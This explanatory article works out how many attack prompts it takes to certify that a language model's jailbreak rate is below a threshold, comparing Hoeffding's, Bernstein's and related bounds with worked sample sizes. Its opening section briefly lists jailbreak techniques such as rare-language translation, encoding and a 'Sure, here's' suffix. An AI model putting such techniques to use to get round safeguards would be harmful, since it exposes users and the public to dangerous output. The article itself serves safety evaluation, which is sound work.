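# How many prompts it takes to certify a low jailbreak rate: Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds, and when their independence assumption fails

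## What it means to certify a low jailbreak rate

Companies that build large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to stop them from producing dangerous output such as working malware or instructions for a weapon. They train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and in some cases run monitors that check the model's reasoning before it answers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a post on the site of the research organization FAR.AI, calls these measures safeguards and defines a jailbreak as any technique that gets past them. Some jailbreaks translate a request into a language that was rare in the model's training data. Others encode the request, or add a suffix telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's". An attack prompt is the text the attacker sends, which may be the harmful request itself or a version transformed by a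 jailbreak.

Before a release, evaluators run a batch of attack prompts and count how many succeed. Often they also want to state, with a given confidence, that the model produces harmful output on fewer than, say, 1 in 1,000 attack prompts. They can calculate how many prompts this takes using elementary probability, but the answer varies by orders of magnitude depending on the exact claim and which facts about the outcomes they use.

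### Outcomes, judges and rates

The model responds to each attack prompt, and a judge decides whether the response is harmful. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. The score for one prompt, called the outcome, X, is usually 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. *ACTR* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety, takes the common approach of having the language model GPT-4o check whether each response meaningfully complies with the malicious intent of the query. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses a classifier that returns 1 or 0.

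Responses can also be scored on a finer scale. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) objects that a pass-or-fail verdict ignores how much a response would help an attacker. Its judge gives every refusal a 0. It rates any other response from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and averages them. A response rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness therefore scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

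The jailbreak rate, p, is the average outcome over a stated distribution or set of attack prompts. Most papers call it the attack success rate, but they also use that name for the rate observed in a test, such as 2 harmful responses in 500, or 0.4%. Here p always means the underlying rate, which the evaluator would find by drawing prompts from the same source forever. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the observed rate as an estimate of an "attack success probability", which has no definite value until somebody specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests are included and what the attacker may do.

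So p depends on the evaluation as well as the model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports low rates when the evaluator sends each unaltered harmful prompt once, and substantially higher rates when the evaluator repeats each prompt 100 times. The rates also changed with the choice of judge. A claim that "the jailbreak rate is below 1 in 1,000" is incomplete without the source of the prompts, the judge and the number of attempts per prompt.

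### Why a clean run does not mean a rate of zero

Suppose a model fails on one attack prompt in ten, and an evaluator tests it on ten prompts, each drawn independently at random. About 35% of such tests (0.9^10) would show no failures, even though the model is rather easy to jailbreak.

Rarer failures are even easier to miss, and public attack sets are small. AdvBench, a widely used collection that a language model generated, has 520 prompts. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them text-only, and StrongREJECT has 313 prompts. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, put the common jailbreak sets at 100 to 500 prompts and found papers that used as few as 40. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the chance that a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce no harmful output in runs of these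 sizes. The chance is 73.1% with 313 prompts and 59.4% with 520, so a model exactly at that threshold would probably get through either set without a failure.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, includes a test with 300 election-related prompts that violate the company's usage policy. The prompts are direct harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, so the test is easier than most in this field. The model gave harmless responses to 100% of them on the claude.ai website and to 99.67% through the programming interface without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model). The 99.67% amounts to one harmful response in 300. The table lists a margin of ±0.66 percentage points for the 99.67% and none for the 100%, but the 100% is also uncertain. Even 300 harmless responses, if independent, show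 with 95% confidence only that the rate of harmful responses to prompts of that kind is below about 1%.

The useful claim is therefore that the model's true jailbreak rate, p, is below a threshold τ with confidence 1 − δ. The evaluator should fix τ before seeing any results. The error probability, δ, is the largest acceptable chance that the procedure certifies a model whose true rate is above τ, so δ = 0.05 gives 95% confidence.

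An evaluator gets such a statement from an upper confidence bound, which is a number U, computed from the test results, that is at or above the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. The evaluator certifies the model if and only if U is below τ. If the model's true rate is above τ, it can be certified only when U is below the true rate, which happens with probability at most δ.

The bound is one-sided because certification only needs to guard against a model whose true jailbreak rate is higher than certified. The evaluator can therefore assign the whole error probability to the upper end, which lowers the bound modestly without requiring more prompts. For zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts, Kaur gives a one-sided 95% bound of 0.57%, while the upper end of the usual two-sided 95% interval would be 0.71%.

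### What the confidence refers to

The 95% in "95% confidence" describes how the procedure performs over repeated use. The true rate is a fixed number, and the randomness comes from the draw of the prompts and, for many models, from the sampling of the response. The test therefore does not support the claim that there is a 95% chance that this model's rate is below the threshold.

With δ = 0.05, far more than 5% of the certificates can still be wrong. Suppose a laboratory screens 1,000 candidate models, of which 900 have true jailbreak rates above the threshold. The procedure may wrongly certify up to 45 of those 900 on average. If it certifies 45 of them and 80 of the 100 good models, then 45 of the 125 certificates, or 36%, are wrong. The 5% guarantee still holds, because it limits only the share of bad models that pass.

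To calculate the probability that the tested model has a low jailbreak rate, an evaluator also needs to specify how plausible a high rate seemed before the test. Kaur multiplies these prior odds by the factor by which the result favors one hypothesis over the other. For a clean run of 520 prompts, the factor for a rate of 1 in 1,000 against a rate of 1 in 2,000 is 0.77, so someone who began at even odds would end at 0.77 to 1, a small change. Confidence bounds need no prior odds, so two evaluators who disagree about the prior odds can still agree on the bound, but the bound doesn't give a probability for the individual model.

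### Estimating, comparing and certifying

Evaluators ask at least three different questions about jailbreak rates, and a number of prompts that is more than enough to answer one may be far too few to answer another.

Estimating p means measuring how large it is, and the result is an interval with a lower and an upper bound. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successful attacks in 150 prompts, for which the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. That interval is wide, but a developer can still conclude from it that the safeguards do not work.

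Comparing means deciding whether one model has a lower rate than another, or whether a new version improves on the old. Kaur considers a model with a harm rate of 1% and a second model with half that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. An evaluator using AdvBench would detect it only 22.6% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues raise another problem, arguing that many published comparisons use rates that do not measure the same thing.

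Certifying a model means showing that its jailbreak rate is below a fixed threshold. For a threshold of 1%, Kaur finds that 299 prompts are enough, provided that none of them produces a harmful output. AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT each contain at least that many. An attack set that is far too small to rank two models can therefore be large enough to certify either of them.

A comparison takes more prompts partly because it involves two noisy observed rates, while a certificate compares one noisy rate with a fixed number. The comparison also has to resolve a smaller difference, half a percentage point instead of a whole one. But the contrast between 3,679 and 299 prompts overstates the gap, because only the first figure was chosen to give an 80% chance of success. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, well under the threshold, would get through 299 prompts without a failure only about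 22% of the time. A test that tolerates a few failures and gives that model an 80% chance of certification takes roughly 2,000 prompts. Certification therefore still takes fewer prompts per model, but by a factor of nearly two rather than twelve.

### The variance of rare failures

Everything so far depends on how far an observed rate is likely to stray from the true one, and four notions from probability describe that. The mean of the outcomes is their long-run average, which for jailbreak outcomes is p. The range is the span of values an outcome can take, here from 0 to 1. The variance is the average squared distance between an outcome and the mean, and so measures how much outcomes differ from one another in practice. Outcomes are independent if learning some of them gives no help in predicting the rest, as with repeated throws of a die. (Prompts written from one template may well break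 this condition.)

For a pass-or-fail outcome the mean fixes the variance. With probability p the outcome is 1, at a distance 1 − p from the mean. With probability 1 − p it is 0, at a distance p. Weighting the squared distances by their probabilities gives

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variance of a single outcome, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. At p = 0.001 it is 0.000999, about 250 times smaller, because nearly every outcome is 0.

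If the n outcomes in a test are independent, the variance of their average, the observed rate, is the variance of one outcome divided by n. The square root of this variance is the standard deviation, which is the typical error of the observed rate.

| True rate p | Variance of one outcome | Typical error of the observed rate over 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.58 percentage points |
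| 10% | 0.09 | 0.95 percentage points |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.31 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 0.000999 | 0.10 percentage points |

In the last row, the typical error is about one-sixteenth of what it is for a model that fails half the time. But it is as large as the rate itself, so 1,000 prompts are too few to estimate a rate of 1 in 1,000 precisely.

Suppose an evaluator wants the typical error to be no larger than a threshold τ of 0.001. If the evaluator assumes the worst possible variance, 0.25, then 0.25/n must be at most 0.001², so n must be at least 250,000. Using the variance for a rate of 0.001 instead reduces n to about 1,000. For a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the two values of n are 25 million and about 10,000. The worst-case n grows with the square of 1/τ and the other only in proportion to 1/τ, so the stricter the threshold, the more extra prompts the worst-case calculation requires.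 But the variance depends on p, the rate being tested, so the evaluator cannot simply assume that it is small.

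## Computing the number of prompts with Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities

For a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the rough calculation above gave about 1,000 prompts with the variance of rare failures and 250,000 with the largest possible variance. Those numbers of prompts only make the typical error as small as the threshold, and the actual error can be larger. Certifying the rate with 95% confidence requires limiting the probability that the error is too large. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities both limit this probability for the average of independent outcomes between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's uses only the range of the outcomes, while Bernstein's also uses their variance.

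According to *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018), a survey of such inequalities, Sergei Bernstein published his inequality, which uses the variance, in 1924, and George Bennett published a stronger version in 1962. Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 paper contains both a bound that uses the variance and the simpler bound now named after him, which ignores it.

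### What the inequalities have to bound

Before the run, the evaluator fixes the number of prompts, n, and the highest observed jailbreak rate, r, that still allows certification. The gap between the threshold τ and this rate is t = τ − r. If the evaluator tolerates no jailbreaks in the run, r = 0 and t = τ.

The procedure errs when the true rate p is at least τ but the observed rate is at most r. The observed rate is then at least t below the true rate. So n is large enough if the probability that the observed rate is t or more below the true rate is at most δ.

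For a single prompt, let D = p − X be the shortfall of the outcome. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, D is 0.01 after a harmless output and −0.99 after a harmful one. D has mean 0 because X has mean p. D also has the same variance as X, written σ², and always lies between p − 1 and p, an interval of length 1. The observed rate is at least t below p exactly when the n values of D add up to at least nt.

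### The steps that both derivations share

Both inequalities come from the exponential-moment method, also called the Chernoff method. It starts from Markov's inequality, which says that a quantity that is never negative can reach ten times its average at most a tenth of the time, and likewise for any other multiple. (If incomes average $50,000, at most one person in ten earns $500,000 or more.)

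The sum of the D's can be negative, so Markov's inequality does not apply to it directly. It does apply to exp(s × sum), where s is any positive number. This exponential rises with the sum, so the sum reaches nt exactly when the exponential reaches exp(snt). Writing E for the mean over repeated draws, Markov's inequality gives

P(sum ≥ nt) ≤ exp(−snt) × E[exp(s × sum)].

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, one for each prompt. If the outcomes are independent, the mean of that product is the product of the means. Let K(s) be the logarithm of E[exp(sD)], which mathematicians call the moment generating function of D. Then

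P(shortfall ≥ t) ≤ exp(−n[st − K(s)]).

Both inequalities need independence, but only at this step. If st is larger than K(s), the bound shrinks exponentially as n grows. To compute a number from the bound, the evaluator needs an upper limit on K(s) and a good choice of s.

### The step where they part

At s = 0, K is 0 and so is its slope, which equals the mean of D. How fast K grows therefore depends on its second derivative. At a given s, the second derivative is the variance D would have if we multiplied each value's probability by exp(sD) and rescaled the results to add up to 1.

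In Hoeffding's argument, this reweighting changes the probabilities of the values but not the interval in which they lie. A variable confined to an interval of length 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, reached when half the probability is at each end. So the curvature is at most 1/4, and K(s) is at most s²/8. *Introduction to Concentration Inequalities* (Abhishek, Maheshwari and Gujar, 2019) gives the full proof of this step, known as Hoeffding's lemma. For a model that fails on 1% of prompts, the curvature at s = 0 is 0.0099, and the lemma replaces it with 1/4, which is about 25 times as large.

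Bernstein's argument keeps the variance. It starts by writing the exponential as a series:

exp(sD) = 1 + sD + s²D²/2 + s³D³/6 + s⁴D⁴/24 + …

When averaged, the term sD disappears, because the mean of D is 0, and D² becomes σ². Since D lies between −1 and 1, none of its higher powers can exceed D², so the mean of each is also at most σ². This gives

E[exp(sD)] ≤ 1 + σ²(s²/2 + s³/6 + s⁴/24 + …).

Each denominator is at least three times the one before it, so the series in brackets is at most (s²/2)(1 + s/3 + s²/9 + …), which equals s²/(2(1 − s/3)) when s is below 3. Since ln(1 + x) is at most x, K(s) is at most σ²s²/(2(1 − s/3)).

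For small s, Bernstein's limit is close to σ²s²/2, while Hoeffding's is ¼ × s²/2. Apart from the factor 1 − s/3, the only difference is that Bernstein's limit uses the actual variance σ² and Hoeffding's uses 1/4.

Hoeffding's limit makes st − K(s) at least st − s²/8, which is largest at s = 4t, where it equals 2t². With Bernstein's limit, choosing s = t/(σ² + t/3) makes st − K(s) at least t²/(2σ² + 2t/3). In each case, the bound on the error probability is at most δ once n times the corresponding value reaches L = ln(1/δ), which is 2.996 for δ = 0.05.

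| | Hoeffding | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the outcomes | Range | Range and variance |
| Upper limit on K(s) | s²/8 | σ²s²/(2(1 − s/3)) |
| Choice of s | 4t | t/(σ² + t/3) |
| Bound on P(shortfall ≥ t) | exp(−2nt²) | exp(−nt²/(2σ² + 2t/3)) |
| Number of prompts | n ≥ L/(2t²) | n ≥ L(2σ² + 2t/3)/t² |

If an evaluator tests against a 1% threshold and tolerates no failures, each additional prompt multiplies Hoeffding's limit on the error probability by 0.9998 and Bernstein's by 0.9962. For a model that fails on exactly 1% of prompts, each additional prompt multiplies the actual probability of seeing no failures by 0.99. Both bounds are valid, but Hoeffding's requires far more prompts than Bernstein's to bring the limit down to 5%.

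Hoeffding's formula often appears with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), as in Abhishek and colleagues' sample size. That version bounds the error in both directions, but a certificate needs only one. For a gap of 1%, the two-sided version requires 18,445 prompts and the one-sided version requires 14,979.

### Why the unknown variance is no obstacle

Bernstein's formula contains the variance σ², which the evaluator does not know. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, treat this as the main drawback of such bounds and replace the variance with an estimate from the data, which makes the correction term larger. An evaluator who only wants to know whether p is below a threshold does not need the estimate.

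The reason is that a small mean forces a small variance. If an outcome X lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than X itself, so the mean of X² is at most the mean of X, μ. The variance is the mean of X² minus μ², and so

σ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ).

This is the Bhatia-Davis inequality, which *Clustering and Expected Seat-Share for District Maps* (2019) states for any interval. Pass-or-fail outcomes have the maximum variance it allows, and graded outcomes usually have less. Suppose a judge gives a score of 0.5 to 2% of a model's responses and 0 to the rest. The mean is 0.01, the same as for a model with 1% outright failures, but the variance is 0.0049 instead of 0.0099.

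For a model at the threshold, the evaluator can therefore put τ(1 − τ) into Bernstein's formula in place of σ². Models below the threshold can be ignored, since certifying them is not an error. Models above the threshold need a further argument, because their variance can be larger. A model with a true rate of 5% has a variance of 0.0475, almost five times that of a model at 1%.

But a worse model also has to fall further short to slip through. With a true rate p, it gets a certificate only if the observed rate is p − r or more below the true one. Putting p − r in place of t and dividing the top and bottom of Bernstein's exponent by it gives

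n(p − r) / (2σ²/(p − r) + 2/3).

The ratio σ²/(p − r) is at most p/(p − r) times 1 − p. As p rises, 1 − p falls, p/(p − r) does not rise, and the numerator n(p − r) grows. So the exponent grows with p, and the bound on the error probability is highest for a model exactly at the threshold. With 793 prompts and no tolerated failures, the bound is 5% at the threshold and about 2 in 10 million for the model with a true rate of 5%.

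### Sample sizes when no prompt succeeds

If no failures are tolerated, the gap t equals τ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives n ≥ L/(2τ²), and Bernstein's, with τ(1 − τ) for the variance, gives n ≥ L(8/(3τ) − 2). At 95% confidence these are roughly 1.5/τ² and 8/τ.

For a threshold of 1%, Hoeffding's formula gives 2.9957/0.0002 = 14,978.7, so the evaluator needs 14,979 prompts. Bernstein's formula gives 2.9957 × (0.0198 + 0.02/3)/0.0001 = 792.9, where 0.0198 is 2σ² and 0.02/3 is 2t/3, so 793 prompts are enough.

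| Threshold τ | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14,979 | 793 | 19 |
| 0.1% | 1,497,867 | 7,983 | 188 |
| 0.01% | 149,786,614 | 79,881 | 1,875 |

The general ratio follows from dividing one formula by the other. L and t² cancel, leaving

Hoeffding's n / Bernstein's n = 1/(4σ² + 4t/3).

For a small threshold τ and no failures, σ² is close to τ and t equals τ. The denominator is then about 4τ + 4τ/3 = 16τ/3, so the ratio is about 3/(16τ). At a threshold of 1%, this gives 18.75, close to the 19 in the table. Making the threshold ten times stricter increases the ratio about tenfold.

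The choice of inequality can decide whether a test is possible at all. Bernstein's inequality requires 7,983 attack prompts, which is about 15 times the size of AdvBench but still feasible to collect. Hoeffding's requires 1.5 million, and for a threshold of 1 in 10,000 it requires 150 million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) generated more than 3 million responses, but these were 10,000 responses to each of the 313 StrongREJECT queries, whereas an evaluator using Hoeffding's inequality would have to collect that many separate prompts.

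At 95% confidence, using the variance reduces the number of prompts more than the exponential method does. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance but not the exponential method, bounds the probability of a deviation of t or more by σ²/(nt²). With the same variance of 0.0099 and a threshold of 1%, it requires 1,980 prompts, which is two and a half times Bernstein's figure but less than a seventh of Hoeffding's. The exponential method matters more at higher confidence, because it makes n grow with ln(1/δ), whereas Chebyshev's inequality makes it grow with 1/δ. At 99.9% confidence, Bernstein's inequality requires 1,829 prompts, Hoeffding's 34,539 and Chebyshev's 99,000.

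An evaluator who already has a set of prompts can instead calculate what jailbreak rate a run with no harmful outputs would rule out. Maurer and Pontil state Hoeffding's inequality in this form, in which the true rate exceeds the observed rate by more than √(L/(2n)) with probability at most δ. For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and no harmful outputs, this gives an upper confidence bound of 5.4%. Solving Bernstein's formula for τ gives 8L/(3(n + 2L)), which is 1.5%. Both are higher than the exact bound of 0.57%, but an evaluator would draw quite different conclusions from 5.4% and 1.5%.

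Hoeffding's margin depends on the range and number of the outcomes, not on their values, so a model that refuses every prompt gets the same margin as one that fails on half of them. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, has a Hoeffding margin of ±0.192 for 200 sampled items "whatever the data look like". Its outcomes are differences between scores, which have a wider range.

### Sample sizes when some prompts succeed

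An evaluator who allows no harmful outputs can reject good models. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% threshold, would get through 793 prompts without a harmful output about 45% of the time, but would get through 14,979 only about 3 times in 10 million. So an evaluator who plans with Hoeffding's inequality and allows no harmful outputs will in practice never certify this model. Allowing some solves this, but n has to rise because the gap between the observed rate and the threshold is smaller.

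Suppose the threshold is 0.5% and the evaluator wants to certify any model with an observed rate of 0.1% or less. The gap t is 0.004, so t² is 0.000016. With L = 2.9957, Hoeffding's formula gives 2.9957/(2 × 0.000016), or 93,617 prompts. For Bernstein's formula, the variance σ² at the threshold is 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.004975, so 2σ² + 2t/3 is 0.00995 + 0.00267 = 0.01262. Multiplying by L and dividing by t² gives 2,363 prompts.

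An observed rate of at most 0.1% allows two harmful outputs in the run of 2,363 prompts and 93 in the run of 93,617. Both plans use the same threshold, cut-off and error probability, but the second takes about 40 times as many prompts.

This calculation has to use the variance at the threshold, because the error probability concerns a model whose true rate is at least 0.5%. The variance at the observed rate is smaller, 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999, and using it would reduce the required number of prompts to about 874. But the observed rate may be low only by luck, and the test exists to rule that out.

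The ratio also depends on how many failures the evaluator tolerates. As the cut-off rises towards the threshold, the gap t between them shrinks and the term 4t/3 approaches zero, so the ratio rises from about 3/(16τ) with no tolerated failures towards 1/(4τ). For a threshold of 0.5%, it rises from about 38 towards 50. Both sample sizes also become very large, since each grows roughly with 1/t² once the gap is small. Halving the gap from 0.4% to 0.2% increases Hoeffding's size from 93,617 to 374,467 and Bernstein's from 2,363 to 8,451.

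### Where the advantage disappears

Bernstein's inequality requires fewer prompts than Hoeffding's whenever 4σ² + 4t/3 is below 1. This condition fails if the variance σ² is close to its maximum of 1/4, which happens for jailbreak rates near one half, or if the gap t is large.

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a rate is below 50% and will accept an observed rate of 45%. Hoeffding's formula requires 600 prompts and Bernstein's requires 640, because the variance is at its maximum when the rate is 50% and the term 2t/3 adds a little to the total. If the evaluator tolerates no failures, the gap t equals the 50% threshold, and Hoeffding's formula requires 6 prompts and Bernstein's 10. When no failures are tolerated, Bernstein's formula requires fewer prompts than Hoeffding's for thresholds below about 22.6%. At a threshold of 10%, it requires 74, about half of Hoeffding's 150.

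Some jailbreak research deals with probabilities near one half. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) studies a defence that makes N altered copies of an incoming prompt and succeeds if the model refuses at least half of them. Its guarantee, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, requires the chance of refusing a single altered copy to be at least ½ + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)) for the defence to succeed with probability 1 − ε. With 100 copies and ε = 0.05, that is 62.2%. Bernstein's inequality would require 62.9%, so Hoeffding's gives the better bound here.

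At intermediate rates, Bernstein's bound is modestly tighter than Hoeffding's. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compared the two numerically for a method that tunes a model's settings to keep its expected loss below a limit. With 5,000 samples and a standard deviation of 0.3 times the maximum loss, Bernstein's bound was about 44% tighter. A pass-or-fail outcome has that standard deviation at a failure rate of 10%. The advantage is much larger when certifying rates of 1% or less.

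Even when the variance is low, Bernstein's inequality still requires a reasonable number of prompts. *The Variance of Thought* (2026), a paper on credit assignment in reinforcement learning, considered applying it to a single draw of a quantity between −1 and 1. The two-sided bound never drops below 0.446, even with zero variance and the largest possible deviation. Similarly, if σ² were 0 in the sample-size formula, the term 2t/3 would still require n to be at least 2L/(3t), which is 200 prompts for a gap of 1%.

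An evaluator can calculate the sample size each inequality requires before the run and use the smaller one. Both inequalities bound the error of the same test, with the same n and cut-off, so choosing between them in advance does not use any of the allowed error probability.

### Two refinements

Of the 793 prompts that Bernstein's formula requires at a threshold of 1%, about 593 come from the variance term, 2σ², and about 200 from the term 2t/3. An evaluator can reduce the second part slightly with Bennett's inequality, or remove it because only shortfalls matter.

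The choice of s in the derivation above was convenient but not quite the best. Maurer and Pontil give a sharper form, which they derive from Bennett's inequality. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true rate exceeds the observed rate by no more than

√(2σ²L/n) + L/(3n).

Solving Bernstein's inequality for t gives almost the same expression, but with an extra (L/(3n))² under the square root. Omitting that term reduces the number of prompts required at a 1% threshold from 793 to about 780. Bennett's full inequality keeps the series s²/2 + s³/6 + … instead of replacing it with a geometric one, which reduces the number from 793 to 770. For most evaluators, this 3% reduction will not justify the more complicated formula.

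The larger saving comes from the term 2t/3, which allows for a single outcome far below the mean, the direction that can cause a false certificate. When p is 0.01, a harmful output is almost 1 above the mean, but it raises the observed rate and so makes a false certificate less likely. An outcome can be at most p below the mean, because X is never negative. D can therefore be at most p, but the derivation above allowed it to be as large as 1.

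Maurer (2003), in *A Bound on the Deviation Probability for Sums of Non-Negative Random Variables*, gives a short proof that takes advantage of this. For any x that is zero or positive, exp(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. Setting x = sX and taking the mean gives

E[exp(−sX)] ≤ 1 − sp + s²E[X²]/2 ≤ exp(−sp + s²E[X²]/2).

The series stops at the squared term, so no correction for higher powers is needed. Since D = p − X, the terms in sp cancel and K(s) is at most s²E[X²]/2. X² is never larger than X for outcomes between 0 and 1, so this is at most s²p/2. The best choice, s = t/p, bounds the probability of a shortfall of t by exp(−nt²/(2p)). A model at the threshold is again the worst case, and the required number of prompts is

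n ≥ 2Lτ/t².

If the evaluator tolerates no failures, this becomes 2L/τ, or about 6/τ at 95% confidence. The evaluator then needs 600 prompts for a threshold of 1%, 5,992 for 0.1% and 59,915 for 0.01%. In the example with a threshold of 0.5% and an observed rate of 0.1%, the required sample falls from 2,363 prompts to 1,873. Like Bernstein's bound, this one holds for graded outcomes as well as pass-or-fail ones.

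Bernstein's own inequality gives nearly the same result if the evaluator uses the right limit on D. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* states it for variables that lie at most b beyond their mean in the relevant direction, so 2t/3 becomes 2bt/3. With b = τ = 0.01, that term is close to zero and the evaluator needs 596 prompts.

Maurer's formula depends on the threshold τ but not on the variance. For rare pass-or-fail outcomes the mean and the variance are almost equal, and according to the survey, a bound using the variance then adds little to one using the mean. So an evaluator can get the whole reduction in prompts relative to Hoeffding's inequality just from knowing that a rate near the threshold is small. Hoeffding's inequality requires 1/(4τ) times as many prompts as Maurer's, which is 25 times as many at a threshold of 1%. Maurer accordingly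 notes that his bound is stronger if the mean is below a quarter of the largest possible outcome.

Even 600 prompts is about twice the 299 that the exact calculation requires when outcomes are pass-or-fail and the plan allows no jailbreaks. This is because each extra prompt multiplies Maurer's limit on the error probability by 0.995, while it multiplies the actual chance that a model at the threshold produces no jailbreaks by 0.99.

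## Unknown variance, graded scores and weighted samples

For pass-or-fail outcomes, an evaluator loses nothing by using τ(1 − τ) as the variance in Bernstein's formula, because a model at the threshold has that variance. But graded harm scores, averages over several responses and weighted samples can have a variance many times smaller than that of a pass-or-fail outcome with the same mean. The evaluator can then certify a model with fewer prompts, but must establish from the data that the variance is small.

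### Outcomes that vary less than pass-or-fail verdicts

The judge in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives each response a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Suppose a model gives a vague partial answer, scored 0.25, to one prompt in five and refuses the rest. Its scores have a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.01. A model that complies fully with 5% of prompts and refuses the rest has the same mean but a variance of 0.0475, nearly five times as large.

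Certifying a low mean score is different from certifying a low share of harmful responses. The same paper counts a response as harmful only if it scores at least 0.75, so the model with the vague answers has a jailbreak rate of zero by that rule.

Averaging over several responses to each prompt can also reduce the variance. If the outcome for a prompt is the share of its ten responses that are harmful, the mean is still p, but the variance depends on how the failures are spread over the prompts. If every prompt has the same 1% chance of getting a harmful response, the variance is 0.00099, a tenth of the variance for single responses. If 1% of prompts always succeed and the others never do, the ten responses to a prompt always agree and the variance stays at 0.0099. If a tenth of the prompts succeed a tenth of the time and the others never do, the variance is 0.0018.

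Many prompts seem to succeed occasionally against real models. When *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested Llama-3.1-8B on the 313 StrongREJECT queries, taking the most likely next word at every step produced a harmful response to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random responses per query, 74.0% of the queries produced at least one harmful response. So part of the variance comes from which response is drawn, and averaging several responses per prompt reduces that part. But ten responses take ten times as much computing as one, so averaging mainly helps an evaluator who is short of prompts.

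The evaluator cannot put the observed variance of 0.01 for the model with the vague answers into Bernstein's formula, because that variance, like the observed rate, may be low only by luck. The scores of a model that usually refuses but occasionally complies in full have a higher true variance, but a lucky sample would include few of the full failures, so the observed variance would be too low.

### The empirical Bernstein bound

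Maurer and Pontil estimate the variance from the same outcomes as the mean. Let V be the sample variance, which is the sum of the squared distances from the observed mean divided by n − 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean exceeds the observed mean by no more than

√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The proof combines two bounds. One is the Bennett bound from the last section, √(2σ²L/n) + L/(3n), which contains the unknown standard deviation σ. The other limits how far σ can exceed its estimate: with probability at least 1 − δ,

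σ ≤ √V + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

Either bound can fail, so each gets half of the error probability, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ). Substituting the limit on σ into Bennett's bound gives the term with V and a remainder of at most 2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1). The second term in Bennett's bound adds at most ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)). Together these give the coefficient 2 + 1/3 = 7/3 in the formula's last term, and six sevenths of that term comes from estimating the variance.

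The limit on σ holds because no single outcome has much influence on the sample variance. Replacing one outcome lowers nV by at most 1, and the squares of the largest possible reductions, one for each of the n outcomes, add up to at most n/(n − 1) times nV. This makes nV self-bounding, and a general inequality for such quantities implies that V falls short of σ² by s or more with probability at most exp(−(n − 1)s²/(2σ²)). Setting this probability to δ and solving for σ gives the limit.

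If every response scores 0, V is 0 and only the last term remains. At 95% confidence, ln(2/δ) is 3.689 and the upper confidence bound is 8.607/(n − 1), so the evaluator needs 862 prompts for a threshold of 1% and 8,609 for 0.1%. Bernstein's formula with τ(1 − τ) as the variance requires 793 and 7,983, so estimating the variance takes about 8% more prompts in a clean run.

In very small tests, the last term is so large that Hoeffding's bound is better. With 51 prompts or fewer, the empirical Bernstein bound is higher than Hoeffding's even if every score is 0. Neither is very useful even then, because both give an upper bound of about 17% with 50 prompts.

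For pass-or-fail outcomes, estimating the variance also requires extra prompts when some attacks succeed. With a threshold of 0.5% and an observed rate of 0.1%, Bernstein's formula using τ(1 − τ) as the variance requires 2,363 prompts, and the empirical version requires about 3,400.

With graded scores, the result depends on the gap between the observed mean and the threshold. For the model with the vague answers, we assume the test reproduces its mean of 5% and its variance of 0.01.

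| Threshold for the mean score | Hoeffding | Bernstein with τ(1 − τ) | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 256 | 261 |
| 6% | 14,979 | 3,579 | 2,109 |

With the wide gap, the last term accounts for about two-thirds of the margin and cancels the benefit of the low variance. That term shrinks as 1/n, while the term with V shrinks only as 1/√n. The variance therefore matters more in larger tests, and with the narrow gap the evaluator needs about 40% fewer prompts.

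Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the exact condition under which the empirical Bernstein bound is at least as good as Hoeffding's. With ln(2/δ) in both formulas, V must be no larger than

c = (n/(2 ln(2/δ))) × (√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) − 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)))².

The large bracket is Hoeffding's margin minus the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound. If it is negative, no variance is small enough to make the empirical Bernstein bound better than Hoeffding's. At 90% confidence, this happens with 34 or fewer outcomes, and the limit c is 0.056 for 120 outcomes and 0.147 for 600. As n grows, c approaches 1/4. For a pass-or-fail test with the 520 prompts of AdvBench, at 95% confidence, c is 0.130, so the empirical Bernstein bound is better for observed rates below about 15%.

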